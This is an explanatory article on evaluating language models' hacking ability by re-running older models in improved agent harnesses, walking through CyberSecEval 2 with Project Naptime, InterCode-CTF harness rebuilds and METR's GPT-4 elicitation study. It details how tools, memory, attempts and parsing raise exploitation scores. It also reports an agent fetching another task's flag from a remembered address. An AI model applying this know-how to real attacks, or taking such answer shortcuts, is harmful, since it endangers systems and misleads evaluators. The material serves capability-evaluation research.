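# Re-evaluating older language models with newer agent harnesses on security tasks

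## What a re-run of an older model measures

Security evaluations measure how well a language model can find and exploit weaknesses in computers. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms run them before a model is released, because the results can determine which safeguards the release needs. Scores have risen steeply since 2023, partly because models have improved and partly because the software around them has. A single score does not separate these two effects. One way to separate them is to run the same test again on an older model in newer software.

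### Models, harnesses and flags

A model, such as GPT-4 or Claude Opus 4.6, is a trained network with fixed weights (the numbers that training sets) that takes in text and outputs text. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that turns the model into an agent, a system that acts over many steps. It includes the prompts, the tools, the handling of memory and the limits on how long a run may last. Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out what a fixed model can do, from rewording a prompt to paying for longer runs. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers measured and the score the same model could reach with better elicitation. Nobody observes the second score, so a higher score on a re-run shows only that the gap was at least as large as the increase.

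Many security tests consist of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the solver has to obtain a secret string, the flag, from a test system. Human teams also compete in CTFs. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite competitions, and it finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

A beginner's task shows how an agent works. The flag is stored in disguised form in a file inside a folder. The harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of its tools, which are a command line and a field for the answer. The model outputs a command that lists the folder. The harness runs the command on an isolated test machine, adds the result to the record of the run and sends the whole record back. The model then outputs a command to open the file, which contains synt{cncre_obng}. Since "synt" is "flag" with every letter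 moved thirteen places along the alphabet, the model outputs a short script to move the letters back. The harness runs the script, which prints flag{paper_boat}. The model submits this flag, and a checker compares it with the stored answer. If the model had written its script in a format that the harness could not parse, the attempt could have failed even though the task was well within the model's ability.

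The record grows at every step, and the model rereads all of it each time. Its length is measured in tokens, which are word-pieces of a few letters each. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth call takes in 100,000, and the fifty calls together take in about 2.5 million. A token budget caps the total that an agent may read and write in one attempt, while the context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. Some harnesses keep the record within the context window by compaction, which replaces earlier parts with a summary so that the run can continue.

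Testers also choose how many attempts to allow. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k independent attempts. If the agent has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A task that the agent solves one time in ten therefore has a 10% chance of counting as solved at k = 1 and a 72% chance at k = 12. The value of k varies across the collection of cyber benchmarks behind Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), where the UK AI Security Institute's CTF scores are pass@1, Anthropic's scores on a set of smart contracts are pass@8, and OpenAI's CTF scores are pass@12.

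Extra attempts can change the verdict on an unchanged model. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at a small simulated network when the company first tested it. In the later GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI allowed 30 attempts, and the same system succeeded once. An agent with a true success rate of one in thirty would fail all 16 attempts about 58% of the time.

### Why scores from different years do not subtract

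Subtracting one model's published score from another's can be very misleading, as OpenAI's CTF series shows. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the safety document released with those models in April 2025, reports that o3 solved 89% of high-school challenges, 68% of collegiate ones and 59% of professional ones, with 12 attempts at each. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a score of 27% for GPT-5, which was released that August. This score is presumably for the professional level, on which the company has since concentrated. Subtracting 27% from 59% makes GPT-5 look 32 points worse at hacking than o3.

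According to its July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had rebuilt the challenge set in between, adding more recent competitions and removing tasks that were trivial or tested little of relevance. OpenAI warns that the new scores are "not directly comparable" with the old ones and that models score roughly 30–50% lower. It is unclear whether that means percentage points or a proportion. If it is a proportion, o3's 59% would become roughly 30–41%.

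Epoch AI reports the two sets of results separately, labeling the setup "original" for o3 and earlier models and "refactored" for GPT-5 and later ones. The change OpenAI documents is a new set of challenges. Its description of the harness hardly changes from April to August: a Linux machine with common security tools, a way to run commands, and 16 attempts per challenge. OpenAI also re-ran o3 and o4-mini on the new challenges to get a baseline, so the models don't divide as cleanly as the labels imply. The re-run allows a comparison on the same challenges, where OpenAI found GPT-5 about level with o3, and o3 had the best professional score of the models it compared.

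The series then jumps from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI's later lists of changes to its cyber tests show no further rebuild of the challenge set in those months. However, OpenAI changed the run conditions by letting the November model use up to ten context windows per attempt, with compaction between them. It credits much of the improvement to the model's ability to keep working across windows. Its December post cites the rise from 27% to 76% as a sign of advancing capabilities without mentioning compaction.

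It is unclear how much of the 49-point gain comes from the model itself. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* reports 50% for GPT-5-Codex, a coding variant released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a good part of the gain probably came before the use of ten context windows. But a result from Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models, suggests that compaction also mattered. OpenAI reports that Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction and did not make full use of it. In those tests, on Irregular's own challenges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did slightly worse than GPT-5, solving 9 of 17 medium challenges to GPT-5's 11, and none of the 6 hard ones to GPT-5's 1. The tasks differ from OpenAI's and the counts are small, but this result is what we would expect if much of the gain required both the new model and compaction. Running GPT-5 with ten context windows on OpenAI's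 challenges would settle the question.

Irregular's own series has the same problem, because the model, the turn limit and the mix of tasks all changed at once. The firm, then called Pattern Labs, allowed GPT-5 up to 50 turns per challenge. OpenAI reports that the limit for GPT-5.2-Codex was 1,000 turns, with automatic compaction. Average success on simulated network attacks rose from 49% to 79%, although Irregular had by then dropped the easy challenges, which should have lowered the average.

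### The two-by-two design

The cleanest remedy uses two models and two harnesses and runs all four combinations on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores come out like this:

| | Old harness | New harness | Harness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| New model | 35% | 80% | 45 points |
| Model gain | 15 points | 30 points | |

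The total gain, from the top left to the bottom right, is 60 points. Upgrading the harness first adds 30 points, and upgrading the model then adds another 30. In the other order, the model adds 15 and the harness adds 45. Both breakdowns are correct. Each upgrade adds 15 more points when it comes second. This difference is the interaction (80 − 50 − 35 + 20 = 15), the part of the combined gain that appears only when this model and this harness work together.

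A re-run of the old model fills the top right cell. Together with the two scores already published, it gives the harness gain for the old model (30 points) and the model gain in the new harness (30 points). Measuring the interaction also requires running the new model in the old harness, which testers have less reason to do because it would understate what their best model can do. Studies that run many models in one harness measure model gains only for that harness. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, for example, covers nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 on 71 CTF tasks, with ten attempts per task, all in the same simple loop of reasoning and acting. Another harness could widen or narrow the differences between the nine models.

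To get a single number for each cause that does not depend on which upgrade is counted first, one can average over the two orders. The harness then gets (30 + 45) / 2 = 37.5 points and the model gets (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5, which add up to the full 60. This method is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. With two causes, it splits the interaction equally between them.

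But the average is only a convention, and it matches neither of the actual gains from the new harness, which are 30 points for someone who still has the old model and 45 for someone who already has the new one. A report that gives only the averages also leaves out whether the model and harness interacted, because scores of 20%, 57.5%, 42.5% and 80% would give exactly the same averages with an interaction of zero.

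Which model the new harness helps more also depends on the scale. The new harness adds more percentage points to the new model's score, but it multiplies the old model's score by slightly more (2.5, compared with about 2.3). Neither scale is right in general, so a claim that a harness "helps stronger models more" needs to include the unit. The same choices affect the result when researchers convert a harness gain into a compute-equivalent gain (how many times more training compute would have raised the score as much) or into months of growth in time horizon (the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate).

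Noise affects the interaction more than an ordinary comparison because the interaction combines the errors of four scores. With 40 tasks, about the size of several well-known security benchmarks, and one attempt at each, the standard error of the interaction in the example is roughly 14 points if the four cells are independent. The 15-point interaction would then be only about one standard error from zero. Using the same tasks in every cell usually reduces the error, and so do repeated attempts, but a benchmark that is too small to show an interaction can still be big enough to show a large harness gain.

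Interactions between model and harness can be worryingly large, at least outside security. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. At the harder of two levels, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the data went against this. The simplest harness also had a somewhat different set of tools, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organises the work.

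### What makes old models hard to re-run

Developers withdraw old models from their services, after which outside testers can run them only if the weights are public. A model that is still available may have changed under the same name. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI cautions that comparison values for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from published values. It attached a similar note to values for o1. Starace used dated versions where providers offered them, but could not pin Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to a fixed version.

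The old model also has to fit the new harness. GPT-4 launched in 2023 with a standard context window of about 8,000 tokens. OpenAI reports that in Irregular's tests of GPT-5.4, compaction occurred only every 100,000 tokens, a point the original GPT-4 could not have reached. Larger windows can fill up too. Starace's records sometimes overflowed windows of 200,000 tokens, and the harness for the repeat runs had to drop the oldest tool results.

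Early models also had little or no training in calling tools. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini scored poorly on one coding test partly because it had trouble with the format for specifying tools. In tests on a simulated network, older models did not always properly read the partial solution code they were given. A tester can adapt the harness to the old model, with simpler commands or more forgiving parsing, but then the old and new models no longer share a harness. If the tester leaves the harness unchanged, the score partly measures how well the old model handles the command format. Either choice is acceptable if the tester reports which one they made.

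Refusals cause a subtler error. Developers train models to refuse requests that look like real attacks, and testers normally count a refused task as a failure. OpenAI can test internal "helpful-only" versions, which it trains to comply even with unsafe prompts, but outside testers often have to use the public service, which has further filters. OpenAI says that its classifiers for GPT-5.4 can block individual messages, and that it had switched GPT-5.3-Codex users with suspicious activity to a less capable model. A tester who was switched could publish the weaker model's score as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

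Scores near 0% or 100% hide gains from a better model or a better harness. In OpenAI's April 2025 tests, no model from GPT-4o to o3 could complete a simulated attack on an online retailer, unaided or with hints. A two-by-two table of such results would hold four zeros even if the models and harnesses differed in how far they got. OpenAI counted intermediate milestones to detect some of these differences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one suite at least once, which leaves almost no room for a better harness to raise the score. The effective ceiling can also be well below 100%. Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum on ExploitGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, because its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws permit the attack that the test demands. Near a ceiling, a harness will seem to help the stronger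 model less because that model has few solvable tasks left.

The last obstacle is that the designers of a later harness may have seen the test. Solutions to old CTF challenges circulate online, which is why OpenAI reports these results without web browsing. The older model is unlikely to have memorised them if its training ended before they appeared, but a newer model may have been trained on them, which would inflate the model gain. Harness designers can study the old model's failed attempts, notice that it repeatedly failed on one file format, and add a tool for that format. The re-run's higher score on those tasks would be real, but the improvement may be smaller on others. Testers can guard against this by tuning the harness on one set of challenges and scoring it on another, or by using challenges from a competition held after the harness was finished.

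## InterCode-CTF and CyberSecEval 2 after their harnesses were rebuilt

Much of the case for re-running models in better harnesses comes from two benchmarks, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 and the academic InterCode-CTF. Their creators published low scores in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that language models were still weak at hacking. Other researchers soon rebuilt the harnesses and scored nearly full marks on some of the tests. The models are long out of date, and InterCode-CTF is now too easy to tell newer ones apart. *Capture the Flags* (2026) reports that models from 2025 reliably solved 19 of the benchmark's 20 Python-based tasks. But people still cite the headline comparisons as evidence of what a harness can do, even though most of these comparisons mix several changes.

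### Project Naptime on Meta's exploitation tests

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. In the buffer overflow tests, the model has to supply an input that overruns the memory reserved for it and changes a neighbouring value. The model earns half a point for changing the value at all and a full point for setting it as required. The memory corruption tests cover a wider range of memory errors and give a full point or nothing. A generator wrote most of the programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers.

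The models scored poorly, with most getting zero on buffer overflow, and Bhatt and colleagues judged them unlikely to "disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense" as they stood. But the models had almost no harness. Each received a program's source code, could not run the program, and had to reply in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning. Bhatt and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4 did not support the output format they needed.

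In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, re-ran both kinds of test in a harness called Project Naptime. It gives the model four tools:

- a code browser, which shows the source of any function and where the program uses it
- a Python interpreter for calculations and for building inputs
- a debugger, which runs the program on an input and shows its state at chosen points
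- a reporter, with which the model declares success or gives up

The model can write out its reasoning before each step, and an attempt can last up to 16 steps. When the model declares success, the harness automatically checks whether the program crashed or produced the required output. Glazunov and Brand allowed up to 20 independent attempts because they found that models were bad at pursuing several ideas within one. Success within 20 attempts is a reasonable measure of practical ability because a real user could also use the automatic check to discard failures easily.

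Glazunov and Brand also repeated Meta's original prompt with the same numbers of attempts. Many later re-runs lack this comparison. The table gives average scores in percent. For memory corruption, the scores in every column except Meta's were measured with an added crash detector, which stops a program as soon as it misuses memory.

| Test and model | Meta's paper | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
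|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 1 | 19 | 4 | 21 |
| Buffer overflow: GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 2 | 20 | 71 | 100 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 1 | 2 | 40 | 99 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 22 | 38 | 25 | 56 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 32 | 42 | 36 | 76 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 14 | 22 | 26 | 53 |
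| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 28 | 35 | 26 | 60 |

In the headline result, the best score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflow and from 24% to 76% on memory corruption. Both buffer overflow scores are from GPT-4 Turbo, but the 24% on memory corruption must be from a model that Glazunov and Brand did not re-run, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper. Both new scores also allow 20 attempts, while Meta averaged over its repeated queries.

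The rebuilt harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score from 2% to 71% with a single attempt, and the gain remains under any reasonable correction. Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised the score only to 20%, and all of those successes were half-points, which a model can get by guessing an input of about the right length.

The same rows cover both models in both setups. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo are one point apart with one attempt and Meta's original prompt, and 67 points apart in Naptime. The interaction between model and setup is therefore 66 points, nearly the whole gain. Anyone who compared the models using only Meta's prompt would have concluded that they were equally bad at these tasks.

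Some of that interaction may, however, come from the wording of the task. Meta's prompt did not mention that the program contained a vulnerability, and Glazunov and Brand initially left this out too. When they added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 26% to as much as 72% with 20 attempts. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo but report no such run. A weaker model can therefore appear unable to use a harness when it has not understood the task.

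The memory corruption gain is harder to attribute to the harness. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 16% to 32% when Glazunov and Brand added the crash detector, which changed how the test registered a success but not the prompt. Moving from the original prompt to Naptime then added only 4 points at one attempt, and allowing 20 attempts added another 40. If the extra attempts are counted first, they add 10 points and Naptime adds 34. The tools helped mostly in combination with repeated attempts, which a single figure for the harness's effect would hide.

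Part of the 76% also came from tests that were too easy. Glazunov and Brand found that many of the generated programs contained a check that halted the program on ordinary invalid input, and the scorer counted the halt as a crash. With the check removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score in Naptime with 20 attempts fell from 76% to 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score, at 58%. GPT-4 Turbo still scored 23 points higher in Naptime than with the original prompt and the same number of attempts. With only one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime (22%) than with the original prompt (27%).

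Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs enough ability to chain several tool calls without a mistake before a complex harness helps. They left out models without proven skill at using tools, and dropped the Mistral models after technical problems running them over many steps. The table is therefore weak evidence of how Naptime would affect an average model of the time. The limit of 16 steps was also arbitrary. Doubling it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 60% to 76% on the uncorrected tests, matching GPT-4 Turbo's score under the original limit.

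Glazunov and Brand did not think that their agent was close to replacing security researchers. The tests always contain a flaw, and the model always knows where its input enters the program, whereas much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look. Meta was similarly cautious two months later. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) again included buffer overflow and memory corruption tests, and reports that Llama 3 405B did best on an exploitation challenge without showing "breakthrough exploitation capabilities". But *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a new vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program.

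### InterCode-CTF from 40 tasks to 81

In *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023), Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten turns on each of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, which come from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, with 20 of the 33 in general skills but only 4 of the 19 in cryptography and none of the 4 in binary exploitation. Every success came within the first four turns, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign that GPT-4 could not change its approach when the first one failed.

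The harness may have contributed to this pattern. Later researchers describe InterCode's standard loop as showing the model only its last five commands and cutting each result to 500 characters. The model therefore loses its early findings and most of any long file, which leaves it little information for adapting its approach. Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 and two open models, but could not get them to produce commands in a format the harness could parse. Those models therefore have no scores, although they may well have been able to solve some of the tasks.

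In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks. In September, Abramovich and colleagues reported 72 of 100 for EnIGMA, a harness built around interactive tools. Earlier harnesses ran one command at a time and waited for it to finish, so an agent could not keep a debugger open or exchange a series of messages with a remote server. EnIGMA allows both and adds a tool that translates compiled programs back into readable code. In December, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reached 81 of 85.

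These results are 40%, 30% (Google DeepMind's), 72% and 95%. The model and the set of tasks changed along with the harness, so the harness alone may not explain the rise. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) left out 15 tasks in the Palisade paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*: 12 needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required vision, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. They write that DeepMind excluded the same 15 and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, not 81, so at least one of these counts is wrong.

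The exclusions change the comparison with EnIGMA considerably. If EnIGMA had failed all 15 excluded tasks, it would have solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%. If it had solved all 15, it would have solved 57 of the remaining 85, or 67%. Palisade's simplest successful design scored 83% with one attempt, so it is unclear whether that design beat EnIGMA. Palisade's best design scored 89% with one attempt and 95% with five.

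EnIGMA's spending limit, which Zhuo and colleagues note was $3 per task, also complicates comparisons between old and new models. A fixed sum buys fewer turns from an expensive model, and older models often cost more per token than newer ones of similar ability. In EnIGMA+, their revised version, Zhuo and colleagues replaced the $3 limit with one of 40 turns and repaired faulty tasks, which left 91 tasks in InterCode-CTF.

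### What Palisade changed

Turtayev and colleagues started from InterCode's own loop, with ten actions per task. With one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks, GPT-4o solved 26 and o1-preview solved 49. With ten attempts, GPT-4 solved 53 and GPT-4o solved 43. Because of the cost, they gave o1-preview only one attempt.

They then read the logs and gave the agent its full history instead of the last five steps, and raised the cap on each result from 500 to 3,500 characters. They raised the turn limit from 10 to 12 because agents had often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it. Structured output, a GPT-4o feature that forces replies into a set format, reduced malformed commands and flags. They also switched to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work, and installed the programs and Python packages the model had tried to use.

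Turtayev and colleagues compared several ways of organising the work on this base. In Plan&Solve, the model writes a plan after seeing the list of files, acts on it, and plans again before the sixth turn. In ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", the model writes a short thought before every action. Tree of Thoughts tries five candidate actions at a time and continues from the most promising two. ReAct&Plan allows 30 turns and adds one plan, which o1-preview writes before turn 12. The table gives the number of tasks they report as solved, out of 85.

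| Harness | Model | 1 attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode loop | GPT-4 | 40 | 53 (10 attempts) |
| InterCode loop | GPT-4o | 26 | 43 (10 attempts) |
| InterCode loop | o1-preview | 49 | not run |
| Plan&Solve | presumably GPT-4o | 56 | not reported |
| Tree of Thoughts | presumably GPT-4o | 62 | not reported |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 71 | 76 (5 attempts) |
| ReAct&Plan | GPT-4o, with plans by o1-preview | 76 | 81 (5 attempts) |

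The rise from 26 to 56 reflects both the repairs and the planning step, and their effects can't be separated because the paper gives no score for the repairs alone. Switching from Plan&Solve to ReAct raised the total by 15 tasks, a gain that is easier to interpret. ReAct with five attempts and ReAct&Plan with one attempt both solved 76, so repetition helped about as much here as a stronger planner and more turns.

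To see which components mattered, Turtayev and colleagues took the best configuration, with five attempts, and changed one setting at a time:

| Change to ReAct&Plan | Solved of 85 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |
| InterCode's command parsing instead of structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
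| No added packages | 78 | 3 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Only the first two losses are large enough to take seriously, because the paper gives one result per setting and a repeat run could easily change the total by two or three tasks. The table may also understate how much each component matters, since the model gets five attempts per task and the starting score is so close to the maximum.

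A more serious gap is that the table has no run without ReAct, which Turtayev and colleagues call their most significant improvement, and no run with the old five-step memory. The case for ReAct rests on the earlier comparison with Plan&Solve. Restoring the old parsing led to eight fewer solved tasks, even though parsing has nothing to do with hacking. This suggests that some of the low scores in 2023 came from models that could solve the task but wrote the command in the wrong form.

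### Harness gain against model gain

GPT-4o gives the cleanest estimate of Palisade's harness gain. With one attempt in each case, it solved 26 tasks in the old loop and 71 with ReAct, a gain of 45. Switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview in the old loop raised the score from 26 to 49, a gain of 23. On these tasks, the new harness therefore raised the score about twice as much as switching to OpenAI's new reasoning model did.

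The paper's summary chart makes the harness gain look smaller because it uses the best baseline regardless of model. For one attempt, it compares o1-preview's 49 with the old loop to GPT-4o's 71 with ReAct. For several attempts, the old-loop baseline is GPT-4's 53. Using the best baseline is a fair way to show progress on the benchmark but a poor way to measure the harness's effect.

Comparing 26 with 81 would exaggerate the gain, because the first figure allows one attempt, while the second allows five and uses plans written by o1-preview. A fairer comparison uses the version in which GPT-4o wrote its own plans. With five attempts, it solved 79 tasks, 36 more than GPT-4o solved in the old loop with ten attempts (43).

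Nobody ran o1-preview in the ReAct harness, so it is unknown how the gains from the model and the harness combine. The combined gain could well be smaller than the sum of the two separate gains. ReAct makes a model write out its reasoning before it acts, and o1-preview already reasons at length before it answers, so the two gains may overlap. The number of unsolved tasks would also limit the combined gain, since GPT-4o had already solved 71 and left only 14 for a better model to solve.

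GPT-4o also scored well below GPT-4 in the old loop, although GPT-4o is the newer model. It may have scored lower because it suffered more from the parsing and formatting problems that structured output later fixed. Running GPT-4 in the new harness would show whether it really is better at these tasks, but the reported results don't include that run.

Very little of this work re-ran an old model; it was mainly the benchmark and its harness that were old. The GPT-4 version was gpt-4-0613, from June 2023. In the reported table, it received only extra attempts, which raised its score from 40 to 53. The GPT-4o and o1-preview versions dated from August and September 2024, a few months before the paper. Moving GPT-4 to the new harness would also have been awkward, because that harness relied on a feature of GPT-4o and kept a full history that could overflow GPT-4's small context window.

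The paper stresses that "little engineering" was enough to get these gains, while Palisade Research writes in its summary that elicitation "required significant effort". Both can be true, because the finished agent is simple but took weeks of trying designs and reading logs to find. An evaluator who has two days for a re-run before a model's release may not find it.

### A closer match to a re-run

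*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) comes closer to the experiment that Palisade left out. It tests a harness called CTFAgent with GPT-4 Turbo on all 100 InterCode tasks, with one attempt of up to 30 rounds at each. CTFAgent solved 73 tasks, and the baseline InterCode loop solved 39. The baseline appears to use the same model, although the paper does not state this explicitly.

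CTFAgent adds an improved environment and a database of techniques to the basic loop. The environment has better tools, live connections to servers and hints about common mistakes. The techniques come from about 1,000 published solutions to past challenges, and the harness searches the database for entries that resemble the current problem. The agent solved 59 tasks with only the improved environment and 61 with only the database, which is 20 and 22 more than with the basic loop. Using both added 34 tasks, fewer than the sum of the separate gains, because some tasks could be solved with either part alone.

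Results with the new harness also suggest that the earlier view that GPT-4 could not make progress over many rounds may be wrong. CTFAgent solved some tasks after more than 20 rounds, while the baseline solved none after the fourth. Most of CTFAgent's remaining failures hit the 30-round limit, so a higher limit might have raised its score further, as extra GPU time did for InterCode-CTF scores in later work.

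o1-preview then tried the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo had failed in CTFAgent and solved 11 of them. The paper adds these to GPT-4 Turbo's 73 and reports 84, which is the number of tasks that at least one of the two models solved. It is o1-preview's own score only if o1-preview would also have solved all 73, which is likely for most of them but not certain for all. Changing the model in the new harness added at most 11 tasks, well below the 34 gained by changing the harness.

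One weakness is that the designers had studied the failures they set out to fix. They noted missing Python packages in InterCode-CTF logs and wrote hints by hand for problems they had seen models run into. The database may also have included published solutions to picoCTF tasks. As a check, the paper reports results from picoCTF 2024, a competition held that May. CTFAgent solved 19 of its 46 challenges and ranked in the top 23.6% of participants, while an older harness solved 12 and ranked in the top 47.2%. The gain was smaller than on the 100 practice tasks, where the scores were 73 and 39.

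Training can also make a model fit a harness better. Zhuo and colleagues trained open models on thousands of artificial transcripts in EnIGMA's format, and Qwen3-32B rose from 65.9% to 82.4% on InterCode-CTF. A smaller model specialised for software engineering rose from 0% to 46.2%. Zhuo and colleagues found that it had been failing to follow basic instructions, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to operate the harness. This would usually be counted as a model gain, but a harness better suited to the original model might have produced some of the same increase.

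### Had the models seen the answers?

Turtayev and colleagues worried that their results were too good. Their agent resembled earlier ones but scored much higher, and a version based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from other tasks when it was stuck. In a run on task 16, the agent visited a web address from task 54 and retrieved that task's flag. Unless the address appeared in the materials for task 16, it must have come from the model's training data.

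To test for contamination, Turtayev and colleagues asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and gave it 12 turns for each. It got nine right. Seven of these needed only one or two turns, which the researchers took to mean that the tasks were straightforward.

A correct flag does not prove that the model remembered it, because the task may be so simple that the answer is obvious from its description. A failure does not rule out contamination either, since a model may have read a published solution and remember the method but not the exact string. The test also did not explain the incident with task 16. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini. They still believed that the gains from better elicitation were genuine.

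Memorised flags are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the harnesses, because GPT-4o had the same weights in the old loop and in ReAct, so any flags it had memorised were available in both. Even if ReAct had solved all nine suspicious tasks from memory and the old loop had solved none of them, ReAct would still lead by at least 36 tasks on the remaining 76. This argument is weaker for remembered methods. A model that half-remembers a published solution can use it only if the harness offers the right tools and enough turns to carry it out, so a better harness could increase the benefit of contamination, and the test for memorised flags would not detect this.

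The buffer overflow programs used to test Naptime were randomly generated, so GPT-4 Turbo could not have memorised their solutions. Its single-attempt score still rose from 2% to 71%. Large harness gains can therefore occur without contamination, but this result does not show how much contamination contributed to the gain on InterCode-CTF.

*CTFusion* (2026) compares the same combinations of model and harness on live contests and on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of university-level challenges from 2017 to 2023. With three attempts, GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA solved 19.4% of the public set and 9.7% of the live challenges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 12.2% to 5.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.2% to 6.8%. These drops do not measure contamination directly, because live challenges may simply be harder. But EnIGMA did better than D-CIPHER, a competing harness, on both sets, and the three models ranked in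 the same order on each.

Reading the transcripts could settle more cases than either kind of test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that researchers usually verify a run only by its flag, and sometimes train new agents on the run without examining how the agent got the flag. For InterCode-CTF, a reader could sort the successes that appeared only in the new harness into those where the agent worked out the flag from the files and those where it produced a flag or web address that the task had not supplied.

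## METR's tests on GPT-4 in 2024 and on newer models in 2026

Better harnesses have not always raised scores as they did on InterCode-CTF. In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit research group that measures how well AI agents work on their own, tried to improve GPT-4's performance with better prompts, better tools and more computation per step. GPT-4's success rate on a mixed set of tasks rose by 8 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant. In 2026, METR found that the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own simpler ones. These results seem to conflict with the near doubling of GPT-4 Turbo's InterCode-CTF score in CTFAgent.

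METR ran the 2024 study to learn how much safety margin to add to a test result. A developer may keep improving a model after testing, and anyone who steals the weights can improve it too.

### Six versions of a GPT-4 agent

METR built four harnesses that roughly followed its own progress over the previous year:

- "basic", with a short prompt, a command line and a Python interpreter, in which the model writes its actions as plain text
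- "chat", which uses OpenAI's chat format and its syntax for calling tools
- "all tools", which adds tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision, along with better prompts and fewer ways to crash
- "all tools + RM", in which the model proposes eight actions at every step and the harness takes the one that a reward model rates highest

METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the acting model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, so the last upgrade involved some training as well as harness work.

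METR ran three versions of GPT-4 in the basic harness: the base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, the March 2023 launch version, and the June 2023 update. It then ran the June version in the other three harnesses and GPT-3.5 Turbo in all four. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which was probably built on a different base model.

The 195 tasks came in 12 families. METR ran every task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, which gives 249 attempts per agent and the following weights:

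| Category | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering and reasoning | 151 | 61% |
| Coding and computer systems | 41 | 36% |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 2% |
| AI research and development | 1 | 1% |

The questions included GAIA tasks, hard science problems and rough numerical estimates without internet access. In the coding tasks, agents repaired faulty servers, built small web services or copied a simple game. Both security tasks came from HackTheBox, a hacking practice site. METR chose tasks labelled "Very Easy" that agents could solve without connecting to a remote machine.

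Each attempt had a limit of 500,000 tokens, and success rates had levelled off by that point. The ranges below are 95% intervals, which METR calculated by resampling the tasks.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic harness | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic harness | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all tools + RM | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training between the raw model and the June version added 26 points by METR's unrounded figures, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most advanced harness. METR's own improvements added the last 8 points.

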